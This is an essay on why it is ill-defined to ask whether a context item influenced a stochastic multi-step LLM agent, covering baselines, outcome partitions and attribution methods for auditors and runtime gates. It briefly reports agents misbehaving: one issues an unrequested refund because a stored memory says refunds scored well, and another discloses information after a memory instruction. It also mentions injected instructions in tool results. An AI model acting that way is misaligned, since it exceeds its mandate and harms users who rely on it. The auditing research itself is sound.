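# Why counterfactual influence on a stochastic multi-step agent is ill-defined

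## The agent, its context and the question

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model tools for carrying out a task. The model generates a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which generates the next request. These agents browse websites, serve customers and do office administration. Some of their actions have real consequences, such as changing records, cancelling reservations and starting payments. They read text from many sources, including web pages, emails, the output of other software and notes they stored in earlier sessions.

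When such an agent does something odd or harmful, people ask whether a particular piece of that text influenced the action. They usually want to know the counterfactual, which is whether the agent would have done the same thing if it had not read that piece. For an agent that takes many steps and chooses each one partly at random, this question has no single answer until whoever asks it settles several further points. Reasonable people can settle these points differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same text and the same action.

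### How an agent runs

The cycle behind these systems is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI:

1. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model will read at this step. In Codex this is a list of items: a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of the agent's permissions, the current folder, and then the user's request.
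2. The model generates an output, one token at a time (a token is a word or a part of one).
3. If the output is a message to the user, the turn is over. If it is a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs it.
4. The program appends the model's reasoning, the tool call and the tool's result to the context, and goes back to step 2.

A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

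The neural network computes a probability for every possible next token. Randomness enters when a separate component, the sampler, draws one token from that distribution. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes this process and cites evidence that the randomness is useful, since models perform worse when developers force them to pick tokens deterministically.

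Some vocabulary is useful here. A context item is a separable piece of what the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a tool result or a stored note. The policy, written π, is the probability distribution over next actions that the model assigns to a given context. A trajectory is the sequence of contexts, sampled actions and tool results that makes up one run. In notation close to that of Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, the agent at step t has a context cₜ, draws an action aₜ from π(· | cₜ), and receives an observation oₜ₊₁ from outside. The next context is the old one with both added:

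cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The probability of a whole run is then a product of alternating factors,

P(run) = π(a₀ | c₀) · E(o₁ | c₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | c₁) · E(o₂ | c₁, a₁) · …

where E stands for whatever process outside the model produces the tool results. Every factor after the first depends on earlier draws, and this makes a run path-dependent. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a parcel. In one run the agent happens to search for customer reviews, and in another it goes straight to a price list. From that point the two runs have different contexts and therefore different policies, although the model and the request are the same. Part of what an agent reads at any step is there because of its own earlier draws.

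Early items also tend to stay in the context, because in Codex the old context is normally an exact prefix of the new one, which saves computation. A page that entered at the third step is still there word for word at the fortieth, along with anything the agent has since written about it, unless the context has been compacted. When the context grows past a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the list with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. Bolin notes that this shorter list includes an encrypted item. The original page may then be gone from the context while some trace of it remains in a form that a reader of the log can't inspect.

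An item in the agent's context can come many steps before the action people worry about. One trajectory in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of annotated agent runs, begins with an instruction in the agent's persistent memory, continues through a chain of tool operations, and ends with the agent disclosing information. The memory instruction is annotated as the primary cause, which anyone who looked only at the last tool result before the disclosure would miss.

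### A courier booking

A much smaller case shows the difficulty. An agent has to send a parcel. It has looked up two couriers, A and B, and opened a page of customer reviews. Its next action can be to book A, book B, or ask the user which one to book. The probabilities below are hypothetical, and we assume they are known exactly, though in practice they seldom are.

| Next action | Review page in the context | Review page absent |
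|---|---|---|
| Book courier A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Book courier B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ask the user | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the recorded run the page was in the context, and the agent booked courier A. Did the page influence the booking?

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The courier question could belong to any of them.

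Association describes which things tend to occur together. It is typically expressed as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For the courier agent, we would collect the logs of many runs and compare how often the agent booked A with and without a review page in the context. A difference would not necessarily mean that the review page affected the booking. The agent might open review pages mainly for valuable parcels, and book A for valuable parcels anyway.

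Intervention concerns what happens if we change something. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that we set x ourselves instead of observing it. Here we would take the context just before the booking, delete the review page, and look at the policy. The two columns of the courier table answer a question of this type.

A counterfactual question is about one particular case that has already happened. The expression P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. For example, given that the page was there and the agent booked A, would this same run have ended in a booking of A without the page? Pearl gives the "but for" test in civil courts as another example. Under that test, a defendant is responsible if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action.

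These questions can have very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a worked example with an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant and harms everybody else. Physicians usually prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have in this population. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. Of the people who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. The same set of mechanisms produces all of these figures, yet they support quite different conclusions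 about whether the drug "works".

Bareinboim and colleagues could compute the last figure because they wrote the mechanisms themselves, including the hidden variable for resistance. They prove that without such knowledge, data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Even unlimited passive observation does not in general determine the effect of an intervention, nor do experiments in general settle a counterfactual. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some authors doubt whether counterfactual questions are meaningful, and cite the statistician Philip Dawid.

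According to Pearl, experiments fall short of counterfactuals because we cannot take patients who received a drug and repeat the experiment on them without it. An investigator with access to an agent's model can restore the recorded context exactly, delete the page and rerun the model as often as needed. This is an advantage over medicine and makes interventional questions about a single decision fairly tractable, but it does not answer the counterfactual question, because each rerun is a fresh random draw. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. When the model starts again from the same text up to "blue", it may continue differently. So if an investigator changes "blue" to "purple" and the continuation differs, the difference could be due to the change or to the new draw.

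We can say how this particular run would have gone on an altered input only if we specify how the sampler would have behaved on that input, and ordinary sampling does not specify this. Reusing the random seed is not enough in the paper's example, because the inputs have different numbers of tokens. We need a coupling, which is a joint distribution that pairs draws from the two policies without changing either policy.

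### How far the policy moved

The interventional comparison needs a measure of how much two distributions differ, and two are common. P is the policy with the review page, and Q is the policy without it.

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. An event can be a single action or a set of actions, such as "book some courier". For a finite list of actions the definition comes down to half the sum of the absolute differences:

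TV(P, Q) = max over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The total variation distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. For the courier agent it is ½ · (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The event "book courier B" has this difference, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and so does "book some courier", with 0.8 and 0.6.

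The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome drawn from the first:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Booking A contributes 0, booking B contributes 0.4 · log 2, and asking the user contributes 0.2 · log ½, or −0.2 · log 2. The sum is 0.2 · log 2, which is about 0.139 with natural logarithms.

KL divergence behaves less like a distance than total variation does. It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value, although both directions give 0.139 with these numbers. If the agent never booked B without the page, and the probabilities in the right-hand column were 0.4, 0 and 0.6, total variation would rise only to 0.4. KL(P ‖ Q) would become infinite, because booking B is possible under P but impossible under Q, while KL(Q ‖ P) would be about 0.66.

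Pinsker's inequality, KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P, Q)², connects the two measures. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance. The reverse does not hold, because KL divergence can be infinite even when total variation distance is small.

So the page changed the policy by 0.2 in total variation but did not change the probability of the recorded action, which is 0.4 in both columns. Many attribution methods use that probability. For instance, part of Qian and colleagues' score is a leave-one-out measurement, in which they delete a single sentence from the context and measure the drop in the recorded action's log-probability. For the review page, the same subtraction gives log 0.4 − log 0.4 = 0. Both 0.2 and zero are sensible measures of the page's influence, but neither determines whether this run would have ended with courier A without the page.

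### Who needs an answer

The question comes up in at least two situations, during a run and after it. A runtime gate is a check that allows or blocks a proposed action before the agent carries it out. It would have to assess the courier booking when the agent proposes it, using only the context so far. An auditor works after the run, with a full log of it. If the model is still available, the auditor can also use offline replay, which means rerunning the recorded trajectory with changes to find what mattered.

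Auditors also examine runs that seem to have gone well. Qian and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that receives a question about a delayed shipment and immediately issues a refund. The customer may well be pleased, and the log contains no errors. They attribute the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. Their evidence comes from eight trajectories they designed themselves, which is enough to show that attribution scores can pick out plausible items, but not how reliably they would do so in ordinary use.

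Auditors may ask different questions about the same action, and the answers may come from different parts of the log. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the customer's original request. Their benchmark contains 1,396 such questions, and their best system finds the annotated source in 64.5% of the test cases, against 60.4% for the strongest frontier model they compared it with. These percentages measure agreement with human-checked annotations of the visible log. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish tracing the basis of an action through the log from causal attribution inside the model, so a correct trace does not necessarily show what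 the agent would have done without the source.

A text's presence in the log is even weaker evidence that it influenced the agent. In another trajectory from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a tool result contains an injected instruction meant to divert the agent, but the agent completes the user's task anyway. The annotation treats the user's request as the cause and the injected instruction as a distractor.

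For the courier booking, then, a gate or an auditor who asks "did the page influence this?" still has to choose:

- The baseline context, meaning the altered context, without or with a changed item, against which to compare the real one. "Without the page" might mean that we delete the text, that we put a neutral page in its place, or that the agent never opened it.
- The outcome partition, the rule that says which outputs count as the same action. The table has three rows, but one could merge A and B into "book a courier", or split A by delivery time.
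- Whether the question is about the one action that the agent drew or about the whole distribution from which it drew.
- Which of the agent's own steps to hold fixed. If the agent wrote a note about the reviews before it booked, the comparison can keep that note in the context or let the agent write a new one.

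## Which context to compare with

The "Review page absent" column in the courier table depended on an unstated choice of what the model would read in place of the page. A model always reads some text, so "without the page" is ambiguous until someone specifies the replacement, and different replacements can give very different measurements.

### An email and its substitutes

Suppose a small company's agent has to buy 500 packing boxes and must get the finance manager to approve the cost before it orders. It calls its mail tool, which returns an email from a supplier, Harlow, quoting €400 and warning that the price expires today. The agent then asks the finance manager to approve €400, on a form that has no field for the supplier's name. With Harlow's email in the context, the probability of this request is 0.90. All the probabilities here are invented.

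| Baseline context | Probability of the same request | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail call and email deleted | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Email's text replaced by "[text removed]" | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Another supplier's email, with the same price and deadline | 0.90 | 0 |
| Harlow's quote without the deadline warning | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Harlow's email, from an unverified sender | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mail call kept, no messages returned | 0.02 | 0.88 |

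Deleting the email tests whether the agent would have made the request based on everything else it had read. But deletion also shortens the context, moves any later text forward and removes all of the email's facts at once. The drop of 0.80 could therefore come from the price, the warning or the mere existence of a quote. The context also no longer shows that the agent has checked its mail, so the agent may check it again.

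Replacing the email's text with filler preserves its position in the context and, if the filler is long enough, its length. The agent still knows that an email arrived, so the comparison tests the effect of the email's words. But the agent may also see that text is missing, and if it reads "[text removed]", it might behave as if a security filter had caught something.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the choice between deletion and filler matters. For each decision, they scored a model's support for the correct answer under every subset of eight context items. They then computed how much of the strongest effects involved items that competed with the correct answer and had no authority over it. On 90 decisions, the average share was 35.8% when they deleted the absent items and 35.3% when they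 left placeholders, but the share for individual decisions moved by 7.4 percentage points on average. So the choice may not matter much for a study that reports averages, but an auditor investigating one action should worry about it.

Replacing the email with a typical one of the same kind tests whether anything particular to Harlow's email mattered. In the example nothing did, because any supplier's quote for €400 would have led to the same request. The replacement keeps the length and form of the message but introduces new facts, such as a different company's name. It also can't detect the influence of what such emails have in common, so the same email has a large effect under deletion and none under replacement, and both figures are correct.

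A neutral rewrite keeps the facts and removes the persuasion. Here it isolates the deadline warning, which accounts for 0.20. But someone has to decide what counts as persuasion, and a genuine deadline is also a fact that a careful buyer would want to know. Neutral text can also have an effect. Liao and colleagues rewrote the competing items in 90 tasks as background from the same source, irrelevant to the decision. Combinations that included a rewritten item still made up 47% of the strongest effects on the models' scores, although this measure counts a combination in full even if the rewritten item contributed little to it.

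Changing only the email's stated source, by adding or altering a few words, tests how much the agent relied on who sent it. If the agent would have acted on the email regardless of the sender, the comparison gives an influence of zero, no matter how much the content mattered.

The last candidate keeps the tool call but gives it an empty result. This matches a real situation, an empty inbox, and preserves the order of the agent's steps. However, it puts a false statement in the context. An empty result is evidence that no supplier has written, whereas after deletion the agent doesn't know whether any has.

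### Leave-one-out, and facts the model already knows

Context attribution is the task of scoring the parts of a model's input by their contribution to its output, and its standard measure is the leave-one-out subtraction that gave zero for the review page. In the notation of Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the leave-one-out score of source i is

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C \ {sᵢ})

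where R is the model's original response, Q the query, C the context and sᵢ one of the sources into which someone has divided the context. The expression C \ {sᵢ} means the context with that source removed and everything else kept. For Harlow's email the score is log 0.90 − log 0.10, or about 2.20. If we put the other supplier's email in the second term instead, the score is zero. The baseline is part of the formula, even though people often quote the score without mentioning it.

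We must also choose how to divide the context into sources, which can be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score correlated very closely (0.97) with the sum of its sentences' scores. We shouldn't expect this where two sentences repeat the same fact, because removing only one of them may change nothing. Scoring every source takes one pass through the model per source, plus one for the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reduced this computation by a factor of more than 300 in some cases, partly by using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. The smaller model's scores approximate the large model's, but they come from a different policy.

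A more serious difficulty is that a model may already have learned what the deleted text contains. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly describes a function in an old version of the pandas software library. If the model learned this during training, it will answer the same way without the passage, so the passage gets a low score, as an irrelevant passage would.

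To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned three open-weight models on a body of cybersecurity text and compared them with the originals. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning text and three from text they had held out. They applied four attribution methods to the models before and after fine-tuning and compared the rankings of the passages. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They devised their own rules for turning scores into labels, which could explain some of this failure, but on the two smaller models no other cut-off did noticeably better.

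Trinh and colleagues count the change in rankings as a fault, arguing that a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. A score near zero is right if we want to know whether the model would have answered differently without the text, but misleading if we want to know whether the text supports the answer. We might also want to know how an agent that did not have the fact at all would behave. No edit to the context can show this because, as they point out, removing a passage does not remove what the model has learned.

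### Changing only the source

Liao and colleagues' main experiment uses a baseline that does not change the content. They assembled 450 tasks, 250 of their own and 200 from existing benchmarks, in which an agent has to choose its next action. In each task they examined three decisions, the choice of tool and two of the values the agent passes to it, for a total of 1,350. A rule in the prompt allows current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies to determine the decision, and excludes external notes and outdated or neighbouring records.

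They then added a proposition to the prompt and ran the model twice, once with a marker for a trusted, current source and once with a marker for an untrusted, external one. The task, wording, position and rule stayed the same. Some propositions supported the correct decision, such as "C3100 requests an item exchange" when the exchange tool was the right one. Others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items".

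Across five models, changing the marker altered the decision in 5.4% of the competing cases and 1.7% of the supporting ones. The models generated their answers deterministically, so these differences don't come from random draws. The gap between the two rates ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model to 8.7 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When a competing proposition went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong, so the models evidently discounted untrusted text to some extent.

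The models did not completely discount the proposition when it was marked as untrusted. On the four models for which the team also computed scores, adding a competing proposition lowered support for the correct decision by 2.08 with the trusted marker and by 1.10 with the untrusted one. (The unit is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), summed over the tokens of the answer.) Comparing the two markers gives only the difference, 0.98, and leaves out the 1.10 drop that the proposition caused even under a label that denied it any authority. An auditor who wants to know whether untrusted text moved the agent needs the context with no proposition as the baseline.

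How one changes the source also matters. In a looser version of the test, Liao and colleagues presented the competing item either in its original form or rewritten as trusted, current information. The difference was 7.56, compared with 0.98 in the stricter test. The rewriting changed more than a marker, and the prompts differed in other ways, so we can't say how much of the larger figure reflects the source alone.

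They also found that an item's effect depends on what else is in the context. In one task, a user authorises two bags for a flight, but the context also contains an outdated preference for four. Qwen3-4B, one of the models, answered two. When they removed the user's authorisation, it answered four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. In 2.4% of their comparisons, the answer was likewise right with everything present, wrong without the valid item, and right again once the competing items were also removed. A test on the full context would not have revealed that the old preference could determine the answer.

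These percentages come from tasks built to contain conflicting evidence, so they don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. The models all date from 2024 or 2025. The marker is only text in the prompt, whereas a working agent receives emails through one tool and user requests through another. The experiment does not test whether agents keep track of those channels.

### This rather than that

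Philosophers have discussed the same problem. Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causation relates four things: a cause, an effect and an alternative to each. A full causal claim has the form "C rather than C* caused E rather than E*", though in ordinary speech the circumstances usually supply the alternatives. On this account, it is true that Harlow's email rather than no email caused the approval request, and false that Harlow's email rather than another supplier's did. These two judgments are consistent, and there is no further fact about whether the email caused the request independently of any alternatives.

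Other philosophers hold that causation relates two events and that only explanations involve contrasts. An auditor doesn't need to take a side, because even if there is a plain fact about what caused the request, the auditor can't compute the difference between two policies until both contexts exist.

Researchers who explain the predictions of neural networks had run into this before there were agents. Integrated Gradients is a method that scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel, by comparing the input x with a baseline input x′. If f is the network's output, the score of feature i is

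IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

To score feature i, we move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, add up how steeply the output responds to the feature along the way, and multiply by how far the feature has moved. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any baseline, so this property, called completeness, does not help in choosing one.

A common choice is a baseline of all zeros, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that the method then gives no importance to any feature whose value is zero. If a medical model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the method gives blood sugar no importance, although such a reading would be fatal. Similarly, with a black baseline image, the method gives no importance to black objects.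 The paper also discusses several alternatives. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, and a random image may match the real one at some pixels. Averaging over many random images reduces that problem but requires choosing a distribution to draw them from.

Explanations based on Shapley values have a similar gap. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and averages a player's contribution over the possible coalitions of other players. It is clear what it means for a player to be absent from a game, but a model's features have no natural state of absence. Whoever computes the values therefore has to define one, and different definitions give different scores.

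*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some purposes, choosing a better baseline does not solve the problem. The theorems cover methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

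Suppose two models use only an applicant's income to estimate the chance that a bank will approve a loan. Both give 0.6 at an income of 50,000 and 0.1 at the baseline income of zero. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.5 in both models. But near 50,000, the first model's estimate could be rising with income and the second's falling, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

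The general theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input. Over all the models in a sufficiently rich class, the user's worst-case results satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of correctly recognising the one behaviour and the other. Random guessing achieves equality. The class must be able to represent enough functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The proof relies on this last condition, since one can alter a model far from the input until the scores come out the same. In experiments on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much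 simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups can avoid it.

We can still measure an email's influence. Leave-one-out scores don't generally add up to a fixed total, so the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't apply to them. The score of 2.20 for Harlow's email correctly measures the effect of deleting it. But we can't infer from that score what the agent would have done with a higher price, because nobody has run the agent in that context.

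### How far a purpose settles the matter

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then testing the model directly on the inputs that matter for it. They show that this works for detecting whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, provided its output can't change too abruptly. With ten features, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a small response more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

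In the packing-box example, a stated purpose helps a lot in choosing the baseline. If the company is considering a filter that would keep suppliers' emails away from the agent, the relevant baseline is the empty result the agent would then see, and the effect is 0.88. If the finance manager suspects that Harlow's deadline was a trick, the baseline is the same quote without the deadline, and the effect is 0.20. The company and the finance manager don't disagree about the email, because they are asking about different changes. Once each has specified the change, the model can be run on it.

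But a purpose often selects a type of baseline and leaves the particular context open. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Harlow's email was more influential than suppliers' emails usually are. The auditor still has to choose which emails to substitute for it. If they are all quotes like Harlow's, the effect is zero. If half are instead notices that boxes are out of stock, which give a probability of 0.10, the average is 0.50 and the effect is 0.40. The company could draw the substitutes from its own inbox, which seems reasonable unless a fraudster has sent it fifty emails with the same trick, because each would then look harmless compared with the others.

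Some purposes also need a comparison context that nobody can construct, as with facts the model has learned. In a longer run, the agent may have written notes that mention Harlow. Removing the email but keeping those notes produces a history the agent would probably never have written.

People can also have conflicting purposes. A supplier accused of manipulating the agent will want the comparison with another supplier's email, which gives zero. The company that approved the purchase may prefer deletion, which gives 0.80. Both comparisons are legitimate, and choosing between them requires a view about what the supplier was responsible for, which can't be determined by measuring the agent. The designers of a runtime gate choose the baseline in advance for everyone who uses it, as with the reference context in AttriGuard, a defence against injected instructions. An auditor can choose after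 the run and so fit the baseline to the case better, but can also look at all six results and report the convenient one. It is safer to choose the baseline before running the comparison and, if several suit the purpose, to report the results for all of them.

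## What counts as the same action

With the baseline context fixed, the verdict can still depend on which outputs we choose to count as the same action. The table shows four outcome partitions for the courier booking. The last splits the bookings of courier A by collection time, using further invented probabilities and assuming that the reviews complain about A's afternoon driver.

| Outcome partition | With the review page | Without it | Total variation distance |
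|---|---|---|---|
| Book A / book B / ask | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Book A / anything else | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 |
| Book a courier / ask | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A, morning / A, afternoon / B / ask | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |

Competitors of courier A who suspect favouritism will want the second row, where the page has no effect. A user annoyed that the agent spent money without asking will want the third row, where the page raised the probability of a booking from 0.6 to 0.8.

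### What merging does

The second row gives zero because it puts "book B", which gained 0.2, in the same group as "ask", which lost 0.2. Merging outcomes can cancel differences in this way, but it can never raise the total variation distance. For any group G of outcomes, and then for all the groups together,

|P(G) − Q(G)| = |Σ (P(a) − Q(a)) over a in G| ≤ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| over a in G

½ · Σ |P(G) − Q(G)| over all G ≤ ½ · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| over all a = TV(P, Q)

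So a coarse partition can hide influence but not create it, because an item that has no effect under a fine partition still has none after its groups are merged. Merging loses nothing when all the changes within each group go in the same direction, which is why "book a courier" keeps the full 0.2.

This result is about whole distributions, and the probability of the recorded action can behave differently. The page left the probability of "book A" at 0.4. But if we merge A and B, the recorded action becomes "book a courier", and the page changes its probability by 0.2 because the merged action includes the page's effect on B.

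The result also assumes that we know the true probabilities. Suppose we draw 100 outputs in each context and no two of the 200 have the same wording. If we treat each wording as a separate action, the estimated distance is 1, even if the two policies are the same. An auditor who works from samples therefore has to count some different wordings as the same action.

### From tokens to plans

The finest partition treats two outputs as the same only if every token matches. The leave-one-out scores described earlier use this partition because they use the log-probability of the exact response. An item that made the agent write "12 October" instead of "2026-10-12" could produce a total variation distance of 1 without changing the booking.

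The next level is the parsed tool call, which is the name of the tool and the values the agent passes to it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses a benchmark that lowercases all values and strips punctuation before comparing them with those of a correct call. This ignores differences that seldom matter, but it would also treat "Flat 1/2" and "Flat 12" as the same address.

We could go further and count arguments as equal if they mean the same thing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two calls use the same tool, whether their values are equivalent, as "NYC" and "New York" are, and whether the user would get the same result. *UniToolCall* (2026) first tries exact matching after standardisation, then uses ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. Two long delivery notes that differ only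 in the house number would score highly on ROUGE-L. AttriGuard has its own matching rule for tool calls.

If actions are compared only by tool name, booking courier A and booking courier B count as the same action, because the agent uses the same tool for both. Comparing actions by their effects on the world distinguishes the two bookings, but it treats different routes to the same result as one action, such as calling the booking tool and filling in the courier's web form. Neither grouping can be produced by merging groups in the other, so an item can have a larger effect under either one. An action's effects also depend on circumstances. A command to cancel a booking does nothing if someone has already cancelled it, and a runtime gate has to predict the effect before the action takes place.

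Asking the user and then booking A might count as the same action as booking A directly if actions are compared at the level of plans. Such judgements are hard even for people. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), annotators rated whether pairs of reasoning traces, one in English and one in Chinese, were equivalent, and their pairwise agreement on 60 pairs was only 0.633. A GPT-5.6 judge given the same instructions chose the same label as the human majority 42.2% of the time. Its ratings were nearly always within one step of the majority's, but it never used the label "Substantially different". A reasoning trace is not quite a plan, but an auditor who relied on a model to compare plans should expect similar trouble.

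### Counterfactuals about tokens

The choice of level also affects the counterfactual question of what this run would have done. Chatzi and colleagues answer it by assuming that the sampler adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An investigator who sees the chosen token infers what the noise could have been and applies it to the altered context.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that the token-level method always favours the token the agent actually produced, whether or not it still means the same thing. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the altered scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The method makes option 2 more likely, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear makes it more likely to act recklessly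 with the lion. The same could happen to the courier agent if it books by number and the altered page lists the couriers in another order.

The merging result does not apply to this example, because its proof requires a single rule for grouping outputs in both contexts, and here the rule changes with the scene. If the agent were certain to pick option 2 in both scenes, the token distributions would be identical, but the distributions over "cautious" and "reckless" would not overlap, so grouping the outputs would raise the distance from 0 to 1.

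Pona and colleagues' solution is to add a variable Y for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. Their method has three steps:

1. From the original context s and the observed meaning y, infer the noise behind Y.
2. Apply that noise in the altered context s′ to get a distribution over the counterfactual meaning y′.
3. Convert it back into actions with P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′), and average over y′.

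The third step takes the ordinary policy in the new context and gives more weight to actions with the right meaning. For the lion, this favours the two cautious options. The method needs only samples from the model, and averaging over all possible noise provably returns the ordinary policy in s′. The method still relies on an assumed noise variable, now attached to meanings instead of tokens.

They tested it on two text-generation tasks. In one, they altered the internal representations of GPT-2-XL so that biographies about men became biographies about women, and checked in 250 cases whether the most probable profession stayed the same. In the other, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment and checked the emotion of the continuation. They repeated both tests with topics that GPT-4o-mini proposed after reading samples from both contexts. The table gives the share of cases in which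 the most probable meaning differed from the observed one.

| Task and model | Grouping | Abstract method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Proposed topics | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Proposed topics | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotion | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Proposed topics | 41% | 67% |

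Observing a meaning should also make it more likely in the counterfactual than under ordinary sampling. For professions, this happened in 98% of cases with the abstract method and 59% with the token-level one. For MACHIAVELLI, a set of annotated adventure games, the paper reports only illustrative scenes. In one scene where the observed action caused physical harm, the abstract method raised the probability of the other harmful choices, while the token-level method raised the probability of the same option number.

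These results show that the method does what its designers intended. They are weaker evidence about what the model would have written, because the method conditions on the observed meaning and its main score is higher when it preserves that meaning. Nobody has a record of the true counterfactual to check against. The classifiers also make mistakes, especially the one for emotions, which has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.63. All the models are small, and none used tools. The most relevant result for our purposes may be that, on the same comments and the same model, the change rate rose from 2% to 27% when the team switched from grouping by emotion to grouping by topic.

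Pona and colleagues say the grouping should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and leave the balance to expert judgement or the auxiliary model.

### Grouping by meaning

The usual automatic way to group outputs by meaning comes from research on uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning rather than wording. The procedure, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers count as meaning the same if a model trained to recognise entailment classifies each as entailing the other. The algorithm goes through the answers one at a time, adding each to an existing group if it matches a member and otherwise starting a new group.

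*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to agents' actions. Two calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments entail each other and have a distance of 0. Calls with incompatible outcomes have a distance of 1, and doubtful cases get 0.5. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but it gives distances between pairs of actions rather than a partition.

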